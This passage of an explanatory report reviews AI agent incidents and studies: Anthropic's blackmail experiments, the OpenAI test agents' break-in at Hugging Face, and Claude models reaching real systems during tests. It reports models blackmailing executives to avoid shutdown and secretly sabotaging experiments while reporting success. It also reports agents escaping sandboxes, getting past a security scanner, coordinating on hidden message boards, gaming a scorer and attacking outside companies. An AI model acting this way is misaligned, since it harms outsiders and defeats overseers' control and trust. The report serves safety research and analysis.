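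Backups can reverse a deletion whatever caused it. Kaya and colleagues also ran a set of scripted mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered all the protected rows. But the agent must not be able to delete the backup too. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered only because AWS support had another snapshot. At Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the copy used to recover the data was stored where the agent could not reach it.

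Users often have no such copy. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved data that the user could not fully recover. A delay before permanent deletion can help. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that users could now undo deletions made through its API for 48 hours, as they already could for deletions made on its dashboard. The delay would also help a company whose token had been stolen, if somebody noticed the deletion in time.

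Restricted permissions can fail if an agent can find stronger credentials. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents with limited access found an administrator's password in a table and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, usually after the database had refused a command. The researchers had put the password there deliberately, and the models were small. But PocketOS lost its live database despite having a separate staging environment, because the agent could read a file containing a token that gave access to both.

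## Anthropic's experiments with models as insider threats

The agents at Replit and PocketOS probably deleted data by mistake. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study led by Aengus Lynch that Anthropic published in June 2025, looked for agents that would knowingly cause harm to achieve their goals. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at simulated companies. Models from every developer blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets in at least some runs. Anthropic compared these models to insider threats, people who use legitimate access to harm their own organisation.

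### The blackmail test

The model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and let it read and send company email without anyone's approval. That puts it at about Scope 3 on the AWS scale. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. An earlier version of the test appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, the company's report on its tests of the new model. Willison quotes the system card in a post also titled *Agentic Misalignment*.

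The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement by another model and whether the company had adopted a strategy that conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Under both pressures, leading models blackmailed the executive in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. The table gives the rates for five of these models.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
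| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models resorted to blackmail much less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them. In that version, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs of another adapted version.

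Either a threat of replacement or a goal conflict could be enough by itself to lead models to act harmfully. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. In a separate scenario with no threat of replacement, an outsider who claimed to share the model's goal asked for confidential military blueprints, and all 16 models leaked them at least some of the time.

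In the control runs, the models had the same information but faced neither pressure. None of them blackmailed anyone, and they leaked the blueprints in fewer than 1% of runs. This suggests that the pressures caused most of the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also gave the models explicit instructions, such as not to use colleagues' personal affairs as leverage. These reduced blackmail and leaking but did not stop them. Lemkin's written code freeze at Replit was likewise an instruction that nothing enforced.

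In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test. It does not prove that believing the scenario caused the blackmail, because the researchers could not control what the model believed.

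Judged by the three questions asked about Amazon Q and Replit, these agents had no adversary, stayed within their credentials, and in many cases were still pursuing the goal in their original instructions. But their employer would have rejected their methods and their refusal to let the company change its mind.

### Few options and possible role-play

One objection is that the test was contrived. Anthropic itself stressed that the researchers had limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways (Fortune, 2025). The emails also placed the affair close to the shutdown plan, which encouraged a model to connect them. The researchers acknowledged that another scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, was even more artificial.

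The researchers replied that similar behaviour in models from different companies pointed to a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's models. That answers only part of the objection, since a badly designed scenario could also lead every model to behave the same way. Their better argument was that companies were starting to give agents goals and wide access to information, so it made sense to look for such failures early. In 2025 they knew of no such failure in real use.

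Francesca Gomez tested the objection about limited choices more directly in October 2025 by repeating the blackmail scenario in 66,600 runs across ten models. Gomez borrowed controls from programmes for managing human insiders. With no controls, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.73% of runs on average. When they could raise concerns through an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%. Adding compliance bulletins to the inbox reduced it further to 0.85%.

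Critics of the original study can cite this as evidence that most of the blackmail depended on a lack of alternatives, and companies can use it as evidence for a fairly cheap control. The guaranteed pause may have helped more than the channel, since it removed the deadline that put the model under pressure. Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes used the affair as leverage without a goal conflict or an imminent threat, so the absence of blackmail in the original control runs does not hold for every model.

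The objection that the models may have been role-playing is harder to settle. A model trained on many stories about scheming computers may simply continue the story it finds in its prompt. The experiment with Claude Opus 4 partly addresses this objection. An executive who received the threat would suffer the same harm whether or not the model was role-playing, but the explanation affects how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, because an ordinary office inbox may not resemble such a story.

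*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Among other things, it criticises the field for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, though it says this is not true of every paper. The blackmail study did have control runs and many repetitions. The criticism about anecdotes applies better to press coverage that quotes one alarming transcript without reporting how often such transcripts occurred.

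At least one similar case has now occurred outside a laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the original study's lead researcher, reports that the agent then published a personal attack to press the maintainer into reversing the decision.

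### Newer models and newer tests

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original test, never resorting to blackmail. The company thinks earlier models' blackmail came mainly from their initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Almost all of that safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools.

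Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on situations that closely resembled these three tests only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the training responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. It got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

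The result from training on advice conversations is the most encouraging, because those conversations were very different from the test. A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only to pass it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial temptations like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

There is another reason to be cautious about the perfect scores. Haiku 4.5 was the first model to get one, but Anthropic left full results from an expanded version of the same tests out of the model's system card, which Willison quotes. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

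Lynch and colleagues built new scenarios in which an AI auditor plays the people around the agent. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment it has to run. In another, a start-up founder wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to a personal account. In a third, an agent finds that its company is misreporting a safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The table shows the outcomes of 20 runs per model.

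| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Altered records for the founder | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

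In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, so that the job finished normally but changed nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked specific questions. If it had refused, the team would have known that the experiment had not happened.

The founder's case is different because the wrongdoer is the user, and the model's fault is that it obeys. In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop. An agent that does this on a mistaken suspicion could seriously harm an innocent person. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both favour models refusing to help over acting on their own initiative.

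No model in the table did best on every measure. Opus 4.7 interfered with the experiment least but leaked most often, while Grok 4.3 rarely interfered but almost always altered the records. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models from these figures because 20 runs is a small sample and the researchers had refined the scenarios using particular models.

The third scenario also shows a limit to Gomez's remedy. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 took its concern to the company's leadership, who told it they were confident in the result. Gomez's channel guaranteed an independent review, but here the agent's complaint went to the people it was about. After other events involving staff suggested a cover-up, the agent tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave a junior researcher the evidence and helped word a post for a channel that other companies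 could read.

### How far a model resembles an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) applies the US government's definition of an insider to AI. An insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage security, intentionally or not. The memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, concludes that the risk from AI models in sensitive government work is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. Under this definition, the agent at Replit would count as an insider risk even if it deleted the database by mistake.

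*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agentic insider more narrowly, as an agent that has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, does good work and passes every check, then misbehaves in unfamiliar conditions. The survey calls the analogy with human insiders precise and concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This conclusion follows from the definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly when tested. It does not apply to Claude Opus 4, because a test clearly revealed that model's willingness to blackmail.

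The insider-threat analogy is useful because it focuses attention on what a trusted component can do with its access. But models differ from human insiders in ways that affect which controls will work.

Copies of one model can all fail in the same way. If a company has 500 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to leak secrets under pressure, it should expect about five such people, and the chance of having none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If it instead uses 500 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has this tendency, the expected number is still five, but there is a 99% chance that no copies have the tendency and a 1% chance that all 500 do. Real models are less uniform, since the same model may leak in one run and not in the next, but a situation that triggers the fault in one copy is likely to trigger it in others.

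Organisations often guard against a dishonest employee by having a colleague check the work, but this is less effective if the colleague shares the fault. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The label recorded only whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. Four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. The researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the gap is weak evidence about which developer's models are more honest in general, but it does suggest using a checker from a different model family.

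The labelling experiment is also relevant to the objection about limited choices. When the models had an explicit option to decline, most Claude models usually took it, but some still gave the wrong label. The rate of wrong labels was 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

A model also has no background to vet. A government can examine an applicant's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and can keep checking after hiring them. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training, which most customers cannot inspect, and a good record with one version may not carry over to the next. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests in the conditions where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that would contain the model if both failed. However, a company can put a model through the same simulated crisis a thousand times before giving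 it any access, which it cannot do with an employee.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes one of the institute's experiments in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models were told to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because the model was told to escape, these results measure its ability to do so rather than its inclination to try.

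Investigators also have to infer a model's motives from its behaviour. With a human insider, they might find a payment, a grievance or a message to an accomplice. A model's written reasoning may help, but it can be as unreliable as the confession from Replit's agent. Lynch and colleagues therefore also look at what the model appears to know, which alternatives it has, and whether it acts differently when the situation changes slightly.

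The labelling experiment is the best example of that last method. The researchers kept the same transcripts and changed only the sentence about consequences, so that the label "compliant" would count against the refusals. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The expected consequence clearly affected the label, whatever reasons the model gave. The result does not show whether the model has a lasting goal of its own or was playing the part of a conscientious AI.

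### Estimating likelihood without an attacker

As with the Replit and PocketOS accidents, there is no attacker to study, so a security team has to study the model instead, by placing it in many situations and counting failures. If sᵢ is the share of real sessions that involve situation i, and fᵢ is the model's failure rate in that situation, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ sᵢ fᵢ.

Tests can estimate fᵢ, but sᵢ has to come from records of how people use the agent. The 96% for Claude Opus 4 is a value of fᵢ for one very unusual situation. If one session in ten million resembled it, the model would blackmail someone about 96 times in a billion sessions. A single company could probably ignore that risk, but the developer could not, because it serves all of the model's users.

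Newer models often show no failures at all, which does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

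In the training experiment that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged, ten other models showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs each. For each of those models, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of secret sabotage is 14%, so a model that sabotaged one run in ten could have produced the same result. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the limit to 1.5%, but that limit applies only to the average of the ten models, and a company that uses one of them needs the figure for that model.

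Confirming that a failure rate is very low takes many tests. If a company expects a million agent sessions a year and wants to be 95% confident of fewer than one failure a year on average, it needs to run about three million tests without a failure. Repeating one scenario three million times would not be enough, because it would establish the failure rate only for that scenario.

The rule also assumes that the tests are representative of real use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. If 1% of real sessions involve a situation that the tests left out, and the model fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the limit. Passing more tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit but not the real failure rate.

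A model that suspects it is being tested creates the same problem, even when the situations match. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has not shown how much such suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

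Researchers have measured the effect in one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never committed blackmail in the original scenario. When they suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%, as Lynch and colleagues report. A hundred runs of the ordinary test without blackmail would have put the upper limit on the estimated rate at 3%, less than half the rate measured under suppression.

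## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments took place at simulated companies, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and broke in, without being told to, while looking for a way to pass it.

### From blocked tasks to a break-in

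OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and tried without success to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note on that service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board.

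By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed this and the messages at about the same time, but the behaviour continued. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a known weakness in a program. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

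A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board, although staff had identified it on 27 June. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents had again escaped the environment meant to isolate them.

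| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
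| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own research systems leads staff to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The enquiry on 17 July suggests that OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models. By the time of the alert two days later, the agents were also gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

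### Scale and damage

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted roughly four and a half days, which gives an average of nearly three recovered actions a minute. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to a limited amount of internal data.

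Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and says its published software was clean. When it published the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

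### What the agents were trying to do

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 already active there when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

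To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercise. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any they got by cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

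Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of those 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, although the two were often hard to separate. By contrast, Hugging Face's technical timeline, one of the first accounts, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

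In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Whether the agents kept to their assigned goal depends on what that goal was. If it was to pass the test, most of them kept to it but disregarded their instructions to use only the specified weakness. If it was to show whether they could exploit that weakness, which is what OpenAI wanted to measure, they abandoned it as soon as they started looking for a way to cheat. Some agents drifted further and stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group. Others deliberately risked failing their own test to run experiments that might help the rest.

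The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). But such objections rarely kept an agent out of the attack. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and at most six considered it.

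This reasoning is better evidence than the confession from Replit's agent, because the agents wrote it before they acted and many wrote similar things. The investigation still had serious limits. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records that the agents had planted while working out how to fool the scorer. The false records that the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

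OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

### Reward hacking, persistence and communication

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

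Reward hacking had become more common while OpenAI was training the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a post show a particular time, but its interface could not set one. It gained control of the underlying system, changed the time there and also received a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during training.

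Impossible tasks make this problem worse. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a cheat passes with probability q. On an impossible task, an honest attempt and stopping both earn 0, while cheating earns q on average. Cheating is therefore the best strategy whenever q is above zero, and any reward the model receives for such a task is for cheating.

OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. If stopping earns a reward s, training will still favour cheating unless s is greater than q, the expected reward for cheating. But if the model has a probability p of solving a hard task honestly, setting s above p would teach it to give up. For a task with a 5% chance of honest success, s should therefore be no higher than 0.05. Rewarding the model for stopping only when the task is impossible would avoid this problem, but the grader would need a way to identify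 impossible tasks, and even ExploitGym's developers cannot always tell which of the benchmark's tasks are impossible.

The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some agents a far higher reasoning limit than its products have, to measure the most they could achieve.

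The communication probably grew out of OpenAI's own training, which deliberately teaches models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange information, and the training reinforced that too. On the message board, agents shared discoveries and credentials, assigned each other work and took over from agents that were about to finish. This let them do things that no single agent could have done.

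It also let them override each other's caution. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The message worked much like a prompt injection, but came from another test agent rather than an outside attacker. Beck's proposal to mark every place where agents exchange goals would have helped only if somebody had known that the package service was such a place.

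### The model OpenAI had already paused

OpenAI had seen similar persistence before the break-in. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role, describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took actions that OpenAI had not predicted from its tests.

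In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then publishing the results. Earlier models had given up at the same point. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner that had blocked it.

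OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI announced all this in July, several weeks after restoring limited access, so the pause probably began before July.

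The company therefore knew that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox, and it had developed a safeguard. It left the safeguard off during the ExploitGym run because the run was meant to measure what the models could do without it.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

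### A misaligned model, weak infrastructure or a badly designed test

People disagree about what kind of failure this was. OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned, and the best evidence is that agents recognised the limits and crossed them anyway. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A security flaw can explain how an agent got into Hugging Face, but not why it tried. Some agents refused, so the situation did not force every agent to attack.

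Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also finds the security lessons familiar: isolating anything that executes code, and restricting and monitoring the credentials that software uses. It argues that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new.

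The timeline supports this reading. OpenAI's agents shared a service that could reach the internet, some of the credentials they used were already public, and staff let the run continue after the June alert. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. The alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the one in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

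Better infrastructure might not have been enough to contain the agents. As long as they kept looking for ways out, OpenAI had to find every weakness before they did. It closed the known routes out of the test environment on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had found another by 8 July.

The remaining explanation is that the test itself led to the break-in, because models were told to hack with their usual safeguards off and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, describing the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym was up to 100 times lower when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its products.

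This shows that the conditions of the test mattered a lot. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents run at once. Applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, it would still have left seven. Seven agents could have pooled much less work, but it took only one to find the exposed credentials and share them with all the others.

The test also can't explain the earlier behaviour. The agents that first tried to reach the internet and left notes in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. The long-running model was trying to publish its results. None of them had been asked to hack anything. The model's training therefore seems the best explanation for why the agents looked for forbidden routes. The test made such attempts far more frequent, and the weak controls let the agents reach another company.

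What a company repairs depends on which explanation it accepts. Production safeguards would have made an attack less likely, but a filter that blocks a harmful action does not change the model's tendency to attempt it. Training might change that tendency, but nobody can yet show that training has removed it. A company that fixed only the sandbox would be relying on the next model not to find another way out.

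### The attacker missing from the threat model

Hugging Face treated the breach as an attack from outside and reasonably looked for an attacker with a purpose. It did not know which model had been used, and suggested that somebody had either removed the restrictions from a commercial model or used an openly available one that had none. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

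The mistake about the source did little harm to Hugging Face's defence, because the company could still detect the intrusion, revoke the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines without knowing why the agents were there. It had more trouble analysing the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. The agents that attacked it had been running with such filters off. Hugging Face had to do the analysis with an openly available model on its own machines.

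Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source, so the two companies needed different entries in their threat models for the same event.

| Part of the threat model | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Its production systems and data | Its research systems, and everyone else's systems |
| Source of the harm | An unknown outsider | Its own test agents |
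| Likely aim | Unknown, perhaps theft or sabotage | A pass in the test |
| Quickest way to stop it | Revoke credentials and cut off access | Stop the test |

OpenAI had designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised connections, so it had considered that an agent might try to make one. But it had not expected agents in separate tests to coordinate, or to use the supporting software to get out of the environment. Other developers may have the same gap in their threat models, since Claude models have also reached real systems during tests.

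OpenAI's technical report now advises organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Much of its discussion of threat models concerns criminals who might deliberately use groups of agents. The advice is sensible for potential victims, but a company that runs agents should first add its own agents to its list of possible attackers. Nvidia has since proposed doing this by assuming that an agent is misaligned. The company should also count outsiders among those it has to protect, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test and no chance to accept the risk.

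In the AWS scale's terms, the test agents were meant to have high autonomy and low agency, like the robot lawnmower. OpenAI could let them work for days without approval because the sandbox limited what they could affect. Each time they gained internet access, administrator rights or someone's credentials, their agency grew while their autonomy stayed the same, so the risk assessment that had justified letting them work without approval no longer applied.

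Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, makes a similar criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). Alabi says OpenAI relied on a judgement it made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk whenever the agents acquired a new capability. OpenAI could have done so when the agents gained internet access in May and administrator access in June. Each time, somebody at OpenAI saw at least part of what was happening, but the company kept running the tests that led to the break-in, or soon resumed them.

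## Claude models that reached real systems during tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The test environment should have been closed, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built it had left it connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out.

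### Four incidents in a supposedly closed test

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and found the three incidents the next day. The incidents involved six runs, because Claude had attacked the same company in four runs of one test. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

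The search missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents, and found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as severe.

The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four tests. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to retrieve a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional organisation's machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that its products use to block hacking.

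| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The machine was part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied and altered a real company's user records | The company was real but part of the exercise | It lost access (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) |
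| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

### What the models appeared to believe

Anthropic could only infer what the models believed. Its researchers read the models' written reasoning, inserted questions into the transcripts, and reran the models from chosen points after changing the evidence available.

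While looking for a fictional company, Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real one with almost the same name. It usually recognised that the company was real but misjudged the limits of its task. When interrupted during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not allowed. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's site from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero.

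Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that one website "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if so, publishing its package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and continued. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

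The reruns of Mythos 5 are more worrying. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It avoided the real site only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

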